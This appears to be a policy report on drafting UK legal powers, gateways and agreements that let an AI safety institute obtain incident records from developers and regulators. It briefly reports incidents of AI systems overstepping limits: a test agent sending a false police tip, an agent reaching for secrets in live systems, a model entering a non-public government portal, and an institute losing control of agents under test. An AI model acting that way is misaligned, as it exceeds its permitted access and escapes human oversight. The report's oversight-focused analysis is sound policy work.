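The UK Statistics Authority can send a notice whenever it needs the information for one of its functions, even if it does not suspect anyone of wrongdoing. That test would be too loose on its own for an AI institute, because "studying AI risks" could justify almost any request. A reasonable test would allow a notice when officials have grounds to believe that an incident or near miss may have occurred, or when a regular count has changed in a way they cannot explain. Officials should not have to prove harm first, because they need the records to find out whether there was any.

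The notice should be able to require four things:

- existing records, such as logs, software versions, alerts and internal reports;
- a list of relevant records, including any that the company has already deleted;
- short written answers where the records are unclear;
- a reasonable search for similar events, with a description of how staff carried it out.

Requiring a search matters because companies often do not know what their records contain. A required search of July's tests for messages sent to outside websites might have turned up the false police tip weeks before Anthropic found it. Searches can be expensive, so the notice should specify a period, a type of event and, where possible, a sample size.

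### Deadlines and the preservation of logs

The 2007 Act lets the Authority set the deadline in each notice. That flexibility is useful, but a single deadline for everything would either rush the analysis or delay the basic facts. A law could set default periods of three working days for the software version and a list of logs, ten for the logs themselves, and six weeks for any analysis the company has to produce. The requesting body could shorten these periods in an emergency and extend them for good reason.

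The Act's rule on consulting before storage processes change could help keep a regular feed intact, but nothing in sections 45A to 45F requires a company to keep the records of a particular event. GovAI has recommended that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Britain has a precedent in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UK government's *Data Use and Access Act enactment impact assessment* describes a data preservation process to help coroners investigate children's deaths. Data preservation notices require online services to retain data on a child's activity. Ofcom published its decisions on the notices' form and content in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices*.

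An AI preservation notice should be quick and easy to send. Officials would name the system, the dates and the kinds of record, and the company would stop deleting those records but would not have to disclose anything yet. The notice should go to the cloud host as well as the deployer and the developer. It should require them to keep a copy of the model version and its settings, so that engineers can repair the live system without destroying the evidence.

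A notice comes too late if the company deleted the logs before anyone discovered the incident. The law therefore needs a minimum retention period and a rule that a company must keep relevant records as soon as it discovers an incident, without waiting for a notice. The EU's six-month minimum for deployers would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident. Twelve months would have covered it, but companies would have to store more data and keep personal information for longer. Drafters could limit both by requiring full logs only for uses that can seriously hurt people, and shorter summaries for the rest. A preservation notice should also expire after, say, six months unless the requesting body renews it, so that companies don't end up keeping patients' conversations indefinitely.

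### Penalties and appeals

Under the 2007 Act, a company convicted of ignoring a notice faces a fine with no stated limit in England and Wales, and a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A £5,000 fine is too small to deter a large developer. Even fines from enforcement regulators can be small. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition* (2019) reports that the competition regulator fined Sabre, a travel technology company, £20,000 for failing to comply with two notices requesting internal documents.

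A daily fine linked to turnover would work better, because a company would pay more the longer it delayed. Criminal penalties should apply only to people who destroy records after a preservation notice or knowingly give false answers. A company should face no penalty for deleting logs before it had a duty to keep them, provided it reports the deletion honestly.

Sections 45A to 45F give companies no specific right of appeal. A company can use the dispute process that the Authority promises in its statement, ask a court to review the decision, or refuse to comply and argue that it had a reasonable excuse. A company that refuses in order to test whether the notice was lawful risks a conviction.

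An AI law should let a company challenge a notice before a tribunal within 14 days, on the grounds that the notice exceeds the legal power, would cost too much to comply with for what it would reveal, or covers protected legal advice. The company should still have to hand over the undisputed records on time and preserve the rest until the tribunal decides. Otherwise, companies could easily use appeals to delay disclosure.

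### A threshold for small deployers

The 2007 Act exempts small businesses, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff. That makes sense for price data, since a few large retailers account for most sales. But an AI company's size is a poor guide to the damage it can do, because a developer with 30 employees could release a model that thousands of hospitals use.

The exemption should therefore apply only to deployers. A small clinic would not have to supply regular counts or answer routine notices, and the institute would go to the clinic's supplier instead. But after a death or serious injury, even a small clinic should have to preserve its records and answer a short list of questions, because nobody else may know what its staff saw on the screen. The requesting body could send someone to help, which would cost little because only a few cases a year would need it.

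### Personal data, contracts and trade secrets

Incident records often contain personal data. A triage conversation may include a patient's name, symptoms and medicines, and the name stays in the text the patient typed even if it is removed from a database field. Data protection law generally allows disclosures that another law requires, but health data need an additional legal basis. The 2007 Act excuses a company from disclosing records if doing so would break data protection law, and cautious lawyers could rely on this to refuse. An AI law should state the legal basis and require companies to replace names with codes where they can.

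Diamond told MPs that data can stay where they are, in a secure environment, while analysts see only the parts they need. This could suit the most sensitive conversations, but the institute would then rely on the company to keep the environment running and the data complete.

Supplier contracts often forbid a hospital or bank to reveal how a product works. Section 45E deals with this by providing that disclosure under a notice does not breach any duty of confidence or any other restriction, "however imposed". An AI law should copy this wording. It would protect a British hospital in a British court, but possibly not against a supplier that sued in California under a contract governed by Californian law. Serving separate notices on the hospital and the supplier would help, since neither would have to reveal the other's secrets.

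The same words prevent a company from withholding a record as a trade secret. In return, the company needs confidence that competitors will not see it. Section 39 already provides some protection, because its definition of "personal information" includes information that identifies a company. However, section 40 removes the automatic exemption from freedom of information requests once the Authority has passed such information to another public body for that body's own use. Other exemptions may still apply. An AI law should keep the record protected after it is passed to another body.

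### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and some documents prepared for litigation. The 2007 sections do not mention it. British courts usually require clear words before treating a law as removing privilege, so a company could probably still withhold legal advice. An AI law should confirm this, because engineers and managers need to be able to ask a lawyer what to do after an accident.

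Companies may route whole investigations through their lawyers so that they can claim the records are privileged. The law should make clear that logs, software versions and a timeline of events do not become privileged just because someone sent them to a lawyer. The company should also have to list what it has withheld and explain why.

Sabre's fine shows why companies should have to explain how they identified documents. The competition regulator had demanded this explanation from Sabre, and the breaches concerned the company's approach to documents treated as privileged in the United States. Most leading AI developers are American, so the same dispute is likely to recur. Drafters should specify which country's rules on privilege apply.

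### Records held abroad

A British notice has limited force against a foreign company. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the *KBR* case that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a general power to make an American company hand over documents it held abroad. Section 45D does not mention foreign companies, so it might well have the same limit.

An AI law should expressly cover foreign companies that supply AI systems in the country. It should also require their local subsidiaries and customers to hand over records they have a right to obtain. Enforcement would remain difficult if the company had no local assets or staff, and another country's law might forbid the disclosure. Government buyers and hospitals could insist on a right to incident records in their contracts, so that a domestic notice could reach some of them. Britain would probably still need cooperation from the company or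 the US government to get records of purely internal incidents at an American developer.

### Notification within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stronger power for the most serious cases in the United States. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a "national security case" with evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

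For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If staff found someone using the model to plan an attack on an electricity substation, they would have to report it, even if the attack failed. This rule is clearer than asking staff to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm. The deadline also has good precedents. According to Ortega, American nuclear operators must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically modified organism.

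Ortega acknowledges that, under this definition, a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, and suggests that the agency could review each document before release and require certain broad claims. The proposal covers only systems that the public can use, so it would miss unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face breach, although the same approach could in principle extend to them.

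The effect of a short deadline also depends on when the company is considered to have "discovered" an incident. In the Hugging Face case, a 24-hour deadline would have changed little if it were counted from when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, since the company told the public a day later anyway. If it were counted from the first warning in May, the government could have known about the problem weeks before the break-in. The law should count the deadline from when any team responsible for testing or security has good reason to suspect an incident, even if senior managers have not yet understood it.

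The agency could investigate the cause of the incident using access to the affected system as well as documents. Ortega recommends extensive "black-box" access, which means sending inputs and observing the outputs, and some "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. The agency could then learn things it cannot learn from logs, such as whether the model would do the same thing again under slightly different conditions.

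System access is far more intrusive than a request for records, so it should have its own clause and a higher threshold, such as approval by a judge. It is also risky, because a public institute can lose control of the agents it is studying, as AISI's testing incident in July showed. Any rerun should therefore take place in an isolated environment with someone watching. Ortega would also let the agency order all relevant developers to improve their security, but that is a regulator's job, and an institute with this power would have a much weaker claim to be a research body.

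### An invented example: a missed heart attack

This fictional example assumes that the UK has passed a law with the clauses recommended here. On Friday 3 March 2028, a man with chest pain arrives at an emergency department run by Eastvale Hospitals, a public hospital group. A triage chatbot rates him as non-urgent, and he dies after waiting four hours. Corran Health supplies the chatbot, which uses an American developer's model and runs on rented cloud servers. Eastvale reports the death to the medical regulator on 6 March, and the institute receives a copy on 8 March.

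The requesting body sends preservation notices to Eastvale, Corran and the cloud host on 9 March. This is urgent because Corran normally deletes conversations after 30 days. After a call with both organisations about what records exist, the requesting body sends the information notices on 14 March. It does not ask Eastvale to describe the death again, because the regulator's copy already describes it.

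| Records requested | From | Due | Likely objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and a list of logs | Corran | 17 March | Engineers are busy fixing the fault | A list is enough for now |
| What the nurse saw and did, including any override | Eastvale | 28 March | Patient confidentiality | Use a code instead of the name; the law permits disclosure |
| Full conversation, raw output and safety flags | Corran | 28 March | The developer's contract forbids it | The law overrides the contract |
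| Instructions given to the model, and tests on chest pain | Corran | 28 March | Trade secrets | Officials can inspect the most sensitive parts at Corran's office |
| Internal investigation reports | Both | 28 March | Legal privilege | Withhold legal advice, list it, and supply the facts |
| Ratings and final diagnoses for chest-pain patients since December | Eastvale | 25 April | Too much work | Start with a random sample |

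Either organisation can appeal by 28 March. Corran appeals over its test results. It still has to hand over the conversation, and it must preserve the tests until the tribunal rules.

Suppose Corran's records show that it switched to a new version of the American model on 28 February. Eastvale's figures could then show whether the chatbot began to underrate chest pain after the switch or had been doing so since December. If the switch caused the problem, officials would need to know which other hospitals had received the same version. A second notice could require Corran to provide its list of those hospitals within three days. The medical regulator could then warn them while the institute asked the developer what had changed in the model, though a British notice might not be able to compel the developer to answer.

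## Drafting access to records held by other regulators

A regulator that shares incident records with an AI safety institute may commit a crime. Suppose a British bank tells the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that its chatbot began giving customers wrong advice about debt after an update to the underlying model, and an FCA official wants to share the report with AISI. Under section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the official normally needs consent from the bank that supplied the information and from anyone else it relates to. That includes the model's developer, which has little reason to agree.

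Parliament restricted what regulators can disclose so that firms would speak openly to them, and an institute should want to preserve that openness. But the restrictions apply even when a regulator wants to share its records. A memorandum of understanding creates no new legal powers, so only legislation can lift the restrictions.

### Four British bars on disclosure

Four laws show how the bars differ. None of them names AISI as a permitted recipient.

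| Law | What it protects | Maximum penalty | Can AISI receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 348 | Information about anyone's business or other affairs that the financial regulators receive for their work | Two years in prison | Perhaps, through the Secretary of State |
| Communications Act 2003, section 393 | Information about a particular business that Ofcom obtains by using its legal powers | Two years in prison | Not for its own research |
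| Enterprise Act 2002, Part 9 | Information about a person or business that public bodies receive under competition and consumer laws | Two years in prison | Only for functions under listed laws |
| Data Protection Act 2018, section 132 | Information about an identifiable person or business that the data protection regulator receives and that is not already public | A fine | Only with consent, to help the regulator do its own job, or if the public interest requires it |

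The financial bar is the widest. It applies whether or not the firm had to hand over the information, and it binds everyone who later obtains that information, so AISI's staff could also be prosecuted for breaching it. It exempts summaries from which nobody can work out anything about a particular person, which in law includes a company. The FCA could therefore tell AISI that 12 banks had reported chatbot failures, but probably could not add that all 12 used the same company's model, which is what AISI would most want to know.

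The Treasury can make exceptions by regulation. Better Regulation's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* (2001) includes one on disclosure to the Secretary of State, and a provision restricting how recipients use the information. AISI is part of a government department, so the FCA could argue that sending a report to AISI counts as sending it to the Secretary of State. This reading is plausible, but an official who could go to prison if it is wrong will want a clearer legal basis.

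Section 393 of the *Communications Act 2003* restricts Ofcom's disclosure of information only if Ofcom obtained it by using its powers, including those under the Online Safety Act. It does not cover an account of an AI incident that a company volunteers, though ordinary duties of confidence may. The Act lists who may receive protected information and what they may use it for. Ministers may receive it, but only for functions under the Act or other listed laws, none of which concerns AI research. Ofcom may also disclose information to help with its own work, so it could ask AISI to help analyse a case. However, AISI could not then safely keep the records to study other incidents.

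The Enterprise Act also depends on a list of laws. It adds a useful safeguard by requiring the public body to consider whether disclosure would significantly harm a business or an individual, and to leave out harmful details where it can.

The data protection regulator has the most discretion to share records. Section 132 does not list permitted recipients, and it allows a disclosure that is necessary in the public interest, taking into account the rights and interests of those affected. Disclosure after a breach like the one at Hugging Face might well meet that test. However, the member of staff who discloses the records has to judge whether it does, and commits an offence by getting it recklessly wrong. Cautious staff would probably wait for legal advice, and by then a company might have deleted its logs.

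### American and European equivalents

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Sector laws add further limits. The Food and Drug Administration can share many unpublished records with other federal agencies, but its governing law forbids it to reveal certain trade secrets outside its own department. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, so the FDA could send it a report about a medical device but have to withhold trade secrets about how the device works.

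EU law binds staff of banking supervisors to professional secrecy. They may generally disclose what they learn only in summaries that do not identify individual banks, except when they exchange information with listed authorities. National AI safety institutes are not listed. The AI Act imposes its own confidentiality rules on the AI Office and national authorities.

### How a statutory gateway works

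A statutory gateway overrides bars like these for a stated purpose. The most important choice is whether the regulator may or must share information.

A legal gateway that only permits sharing removes the threat of prosecution, but the owner of the data still bears the other risks of sharing it, which is the problem British statisticians met. Under a duty to share, an official can answer a bank's complaint by pointing out that the law required disclosure. However, a regulator may forward all the trivial reports it receives, which could number in the thousands, so the duty should cover only reports of AI incidents and near misses.

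The purpose clause should name the institute's work as a reason for sharing records. If a gateway allows sharing only to help the regulator do its job, the institute is limited to advising the regulator on single cases. As with notices to companies, the clause also has to be broad enough to cover unexpected questions.

A regulator needs some grounds to refuse access, because early disclosure could ruin a prosecution. But a general right to refuse would make disclosure optional again. The law should list the grounds, require written reasons, and make the regulator reconsider once the prosecution or other obstacle has ended. Records from abroad need particular care because a foreign authority may have supplied them on condition that they not be passed on, and it could stop supplying them if Britain breaks that condition.

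Rules on onward disclosure usually require the institute to get the original regulator's consent before sharing a record. Under a complete ban, the institute might discover a fault that affects 40 hospitals and be unable to tell anyone which product to check. Unrestricted sharing, however, may make firms hesitate to report to their regulators at all. In urgent cases, the regulator can issue a warning itself, since it already has the powers and the contacts. Foreign institutes should receive identifiable records only with the same consent and under equivalent legal protection.

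Disclosure through a gateway must still comply with data protection law, although British gateways normally provide that it breaches no duty of confidence. A duty to share gives the regulator a clear legal basis for disclosing ordinary personal data. If the regulator has only a power to share, it usually has to show each time that disclosure is necessary for a public task. As with companies' records, health data need a further legal basis, and codes should replace patients' names.

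### One general gateway or many amendments

Parliament could relax these bars on disclosure one at a time, and ministers could start without a new act. The Treasury can amend the financial regulations. It did so through *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information)* (2014), which changed the lists of bodies that can give and receive confidential information. Under the Communications Act, the Secretary of State can add a recipient and a function by order if both Houses approve. Ministers can also add to the Enterprise Act's lists by order. Section 132 has no list to extend, so ministers would have to rely on its public interest test or ask Parliament to amend the section.

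Ofcom's rules contain a good precedent. In 2023 Parliament added coroners and Scotland's procurator fiscal, who investigate deaths, to the people who may receive protected information. It also had to add the laws under which they work, because the Act treats the recipient and the function as separate conditions. An order that named AISI but not its research function would have no effect.

This approach lets each regulator's sponsors adjust the safeguards to its field. But the drafters must find every legal restriction on disclosure, and other regulators have their own. Medical device reports, for instance, fall under separate disclosure provisions in the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. If the drafters missed one law, the institute might not discover the gap until it urgently needed a record. Orders under these laws would also generally permit regulators to share records without requiring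 them to.

One general gateway would cover all regulators, including any that Parliament created later. Its legal effect would be uncertain, though, because courts are sometimes reluctant to let general words in a new act override a specific protection in an old one, especially when breaching that protection can lead to a prison sentence. The best design would combine a general duty to share with a schedule listing the known bars that it overrides. In the meantime, ministers could use the existing order-making powers to let regulators and AISI begin with voluntary exchanges.

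### The Office of Financial Research

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) within the Treasury to study threats to the whole financial system, and gave it rights to data held by both firms and regulators. The OFR supports a council of financial regulators. Before the crash, each of these regulators had seen only part of the system, and an AI safety institute would face a similar problem.

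The US Office of Financial Research (OFR) can require a financial company to submit reports and can issue a subpoena if the company does not. Before issuing a subpoena, the OFR's director must find in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. Whenever possible, the OFR must also rely on data that regulators already hold. These conditions spare companies from supplying the same data twice.

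The OFR's rights over regulators are weaker. The law authorises member agencies to submit information to the council despite other legal restrictions but does not require them to, so the OFR negotiated access agency by agency. Its annual reports in the mid-2010s described legal limits, worries about confidentiality and slow negotiations as obstacles to sharing. Agencies seem to have delayed or set conditions more often than they flatly refused, though this may have hindered researchers almost as much.

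The OFR did obtain valuable records. It publishes aggregate figures on hedge funds' borrowing and investments, using confidential filings collected by the markets regulator. It also filled gaps in data on the market for repurchase agreements, or "repo", in which firms borrow cash overnight against securities. In 2019 it began collecting daily data on repo trades that pass through a central clearing house. For trades agreed directly between firms, it ran voluntary pilots in 2015 and 2022, then adopted a compulsory rule in May 2024. The first firms began to report that December, 14 years after the OFR gained the legal power to collect the data.

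There is no well-known case of the OFR using its subpoena power. The threat of a subpoena may have encouraged firms to cooperate, but the OFR mostly obtained new data from companies by running a pilot and then making rules. This process produces excellent regular data but would be far too slow for an incident.

Auditors found weaknesses in how the agencies worked together. In 2012 a group of federal inspectors general reported that the council's members marked and handled non-public information differently, which could cause problems as they shared more. The same year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, called for a clearer division of responsibility for monitoring threats. In 2016 it found shortcomings in how the OFR and the Federal Reserve collaborated, after each had developed tools to spot risks across the financial system. An AI institute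 could avoid some of these problems if the law required regulators to share records and mark non-public information the same way from the start.

### CIRCIA and the 24-hour rule

Congress gave agencies a much firmer duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. The law makes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the central recipient of reports about serious cyberattacks. A covered company must report such an attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It must also preserve relevant data and send updates when it learns something substantial.

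Under CIRCIA, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. The Act provides that this sharing does not violate any law or policy that would otherwise forbid disclosure within the executive branch, which avoids the need to amend dozens of other laws. If the first agency had to protect the report more strictly than CIRCIA requires, CISA must apply the stricter protection. CISA must also make reports from companies available to the relevant sector agencies within 24 hours. It can share them with "other appropriate" agencies too, which could in principle include CAISI.

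CIRCIA also exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. This exemption applies only if the two agencies have a documented agreement and a way to share the reports. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, so companies have good reason to want such agreements. The same arrangement would let a British bank report an AI failure only once, to the FCA.

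If CISA believes that a covered company has failed to report, it first sends a request for information. If it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. The law gives companies a strong incentive to answer early. Regulators generally can't use an ordinary report to punish the company that sent it, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court, but information obtained by subpoena can go to prosecutors and regulators. An AI law could copy this graduated approach, although a company unsure whether an event counts as an incident might prefer to wait for the request.

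Neither the companies' deadlines nor the agencies' 24-hour duty binds anyone until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Companies objected that it was too broad and duplicated other duties. CISA missed the Act's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. CIRCIA is therefore a good source of drafting ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether agencies comply. A British act should bring the duty to share into force on a fixed date, even if the detailed definitions for companies take longer.

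### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's nearest opportunity to legislate is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which impose cybersecurity duties on essential services such as hospitals and water companies. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill extends the regulations to data centres and managed IT providers and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

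The government introduced the bill in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) explains that the bill was unfinished when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026, but the government carried it over. A Lords version followed in June. MPs debated the bill again after the Lords added a clause on AI agents. ITPro still called it "upcoming" at the start of December.

Under the 2018 regulations, cybersecurity regulators may share information with each other, with law enforcement and with the national cyber incident response team at GCHQ. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) lists clause 18, on sharing and using information under those regulations, and clause 20, on powers to require it. These provisions would help an institute only with incidents that affect the security of a regulated organisation's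 systems. A report about a chatbot that understates the seriousness of chest pain while working as its supplier intended would probably fall outside them.

Members of both Houses tried to make the bill cover AI more directly. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident notifications should state whether machine learning had caused a type of failure new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). His proposal would have produced the kind of near-miss record an institute needs.

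In the Lords, several amendments named AISI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes one from Baroness Harding that would let AISI or the data protection regulator request an interim report after a digital service provider had notified an incident. A final report, including the likely root cause, would follow within a month of the full notification. This amendment came closest to giving AISI a right to incident records, but only the data protection regulator could specify what the interim report contained. Her matching amendments for hospitals and other essential services, data centres and managed IT providers did not mention AISI.

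Other proposals would have given AISI a much larger role. Baroness Kidron wanted certain AI products to need AISI's approval before release, according to UK Parliament's earlier list of amendments. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* connects them to the Hugging Face breach. A power to approve products would make AISI a regulator. If members proposed a right to incident records separately, AISI could win it more easily and with less risk to its research role.

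On 19 October, the government tabled the clause that the Lords added. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's aim as understanding how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, however, points to a narrow trigger, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both may be right, because the power could be broad but seldom apply.

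Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, objects that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. He describes one agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the firm's defences stopped it, which nobody would have to report under the clause. He also says that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. A hospital's lawyer will struggle to decide whether an event qualifies if a minister can't readily give an example.

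The secondary legislation is the best chance to fix this. It could require whoever receives the information to send it to AISI, and cover the near misses that the AI minister mentioned in October, provided the clause is wide enough.

Foreign institutes may get less access. Telecompaper reports that the government also plans to limit international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Those partners would include the United States, Canada and Australia but not Japan, South Korea or Singapore, which all have AI safety institutes or similar bodies.

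### A sample gateway clause

This clause assumes that Parliament has defined AI incidents and near misses broadly, as an access law should, and that "regulator" covers every public body with supervisory powers.

> (1) A regulator that receives a report of an AI incident or near miss must send a copy to the Institute within two working days.
>
> (2) The Institute may request further information about the event that the regulator holds or has power to obtain.
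>
> (3) The regulator must provide the information within 20 working days, unless doing so would be likely to prejudice a criminal investigation or enforcement case, or would break a condition set by a foreign authority that supplied it. A regulator that refuses must give written reasons and a date on which it will reconsider.
>
> (4) The Institute may use the information only for research into the causes, frequency and prevention of AI incidents.
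>
> (5) The Institute must not disclose information that identifies a person or business unless the regulator consents in writing.
>
> (6) A disclosure under this section does not breach any restriction on disclosure, however imposed, including those listed in the Schedule.
>
> (7) This section does not authorise a breach of data protection law, but anyone deciding whether a disclosure would breach that law must take account of the duties in this section.

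Under the wording "receives a report", the regulator's time limit starts when the report arrives. If the duty began only once the regulator had confirmed that AI caused the incident, the institute could wait months. A question about AI on the regulator's form would help staff spot reports that involve it.

"The Institute" would mean the Secretary of State acting through AISI's director. Reports of incidents in which AISI took part would go to whoever investigates AISI.

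The wording "holds or has power to obtain" stops a regulator from closing a file while the company still holds the important logs. The FCA, for example, would have to ask a bank for its chatbot records if it had the power to obtain them, so the institute would not need to send the bank a separate information notice.

"Would be likely to prejudice" is a stricter test than "might prejudice". A regulator would have to explain what harm it expected in the particular case, and could not refuse every request merely because it might prosecute someone later.

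The words "only for research" prevent AISI from using a bank's candid report to build a case against the bank. They don't change the FCA's own powers, so it could still act on what it already knew.

The wording "identifies a person or business" lets AISI publish statistics and general lessons freely. AISI would need consent to name a product, because that usually identifies the company that made it.

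The phrase "however imposed" comes from the 2007 statistics Act. The Schedule would then name the four bars in the table above and any others that drafters found, so that officials would not have to guess whether the general words override a criminal offence.

The phrase "take account of the duties" prevents a circular argument. Without it, a cautious lawyer could say that the disclosure is lawful only if data protection law allows it, and that data protection law allows it only if some other law requires it. The phrase lets the lawyer treat the duty to share as that other law. The regulator would still have to limit the personal data it sends to what the research needs.

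## Writing and running an information-sharing agreement

Once a statutory gateway exists, the regulator and the institute have to decide who sends what, to whom and how quickly. Public bodies usually record this in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which can turn a legal duty into a routine procedure. For instance, the Communications Act requires Ofcom to give ministers information at least 24 hours before publishing it, and DCMS, BEIS and Ofcom's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) sets out how the regulator and the two government departments handle this.

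An MoU cannot widen a legal gateway or bind anyone who has not signed it. In an agreement between fire chiefs and accident investigators, NFCC and AICC (2022) state that the fire chiefs' council has no authority to make individual fire services comply. An institute should therefore sign with the body that holds the records rather than with an association that represents it.

Lawmakers can also require public bodies to have such an agreement. AAIB's *Regulations and MOUs* cites an EU aviation regulation that calls for cooperation arrangements between accident investigators and other authorities. An AI law could do the same and set a deadline, say six months after the gateway takes effect, so that a reluctant regulator could not delay negotiations indefinitely.

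### Three British agreements

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber threats, does not fine companies, and neither does AISI. The NCSC's agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is therefore the closest model for an AI institute. Under the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), the regulator shares information about cyber incidents with the NCSC, either as anonymised totals or with the organisation's name. It passes on every incident reported to it under the 2018 cybersecurity regulations, as those regulations require.

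The NCSC gives the ICO much less information than the ICO gives it. The NCSC will not pass on what a hacked company tells it unless the company consents. If the company may have a legal duty to report the breach, the NCSC reminds it to consider its obligations but does not judge whether the duty applies or file the report for it. In return, the ICO publicly says it looks favourably on victims of nationally significant incidents who work with the NCSC, and has agreed to consider being more specific about how this cooperation affects fines.

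An AI institute could use most of this text, but the agreement has no deadlines or reporting format and leaves the details of data sharing to other documents. Slaughter and May describes a later agreement between the ICO and the National Crime Agency that repeats some of the wording. The ICO evidently thinks the wording is worth reusing, though that does not show how much information gets shared as a result.

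The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and Ofcom* (2026), signed in May, is mostly a guide to the law. It lists the provisions that let each regulator disclose information to the other. Each regulator still decides whether to share. A recipient must consult the other regulator before passing information to a third party or using it in legal proceedings, but does not need that regulator's consent.

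The most practical of the three agreements covers rail accidents. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) looks for causes without assigning blame, while the British Transport Police investigate crimes and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) enforces safety law. Under ORR's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in January 2020, each body tells the others when it sends staff to an accident that is likely to interest them. All three bodies start investigating in parallel because nobody knows the cause yet. The RAIB normally leads on collecting and testing evidence, unless a serious crime clearly caused the accident.

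The lead investigators agree who will preserve, record and store each piece of evidence, and consult each other before any test that would alter it. The police and the ORR may give their witness statements to the RAIB, but the RAIB cannot share its own with them unless the witness consents or a court orders it. The Accident Investigation Chiefs’ Council's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), an agreement with prosecutors, gives witness statements similar protection. An AI institute could apply this one-way rule to what engineers tell it about their own mistakes, provided the law backed it.

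Little is publicly known about how well these agreements work. None of the three requires the parties to publish how many records they exchange. The ICO and Ofcom give one of the few clues in their agreement, where they say they do not exchange enough personal data to need a separate data-sharing agreement.

The AI Security Institute does not appear to have published an agreement with any British sector regulator, though it announces its MoUs with developers, including one on research with Google DeepMind. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the Home Office, a defence laboratory and the NCSC among the bodies it would work with, but no sector regulator. Unpublished arrangements may exist, and it is unclear whether any other country's institute has an agreement with a sector regulator.

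### What to put in the agreement

The draft below is for an institute and a sector regulator. It assumes a gateway like the sample clause above, which requires the regulator to send a copy of each report within two working days and further information within 20.

| Clause | Suggested wording in brief |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Research into the causes, frequency and prevention of AI incidents |
| Legal basis | The provision that permits disclosure in each direction |
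| Sent automatically | Every report of an incident or near miss in which anyone suspects that AI played a part |
| Sent on request | Logs, follow-up reports and the regulator's own analysis |
| Deadlines | Four hours after a report of death or serious injury, two working days for the rest |
| Format | The minimum fields, plus the full text of the original report |
| Contacts | Two job titles on each side, a shared mailbox and an out-of-hours number |
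| Security level | The sender marks each record, and only named staff with clearance see the most sensitive |
| Onward disclosure | Written consent, with an answer within four hours in an emergency |
| Joint investigation | One lead body, one set of questions to the company, an agreed order of tests |
| Disputes | The contacts have two days, then the heads of both bodies decide |
| Costs | Each body pays its own, except for tests above an agreed sum |
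| Review | Every year, with published figures and a named official who must start it |

The deadlines can be shorter than the statutory ones but not longer. A regulator that wanted five working days would have to ask Parliament. It makes sense to put the format and the contact list in annexes, because they change more often than the principles. A 2024 agreement on suspected crimes in healthcare, for example, has annexes for contacts and data handling and a separate confidentiality agreement, according to its contents list from the HCPC.

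A contact list can fix only some of the delays in reporting an incident, as a case from Australia shows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model being tested got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company emailed the agency on 10 September, using a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The agency took five more days to tell the national cyber security centre.

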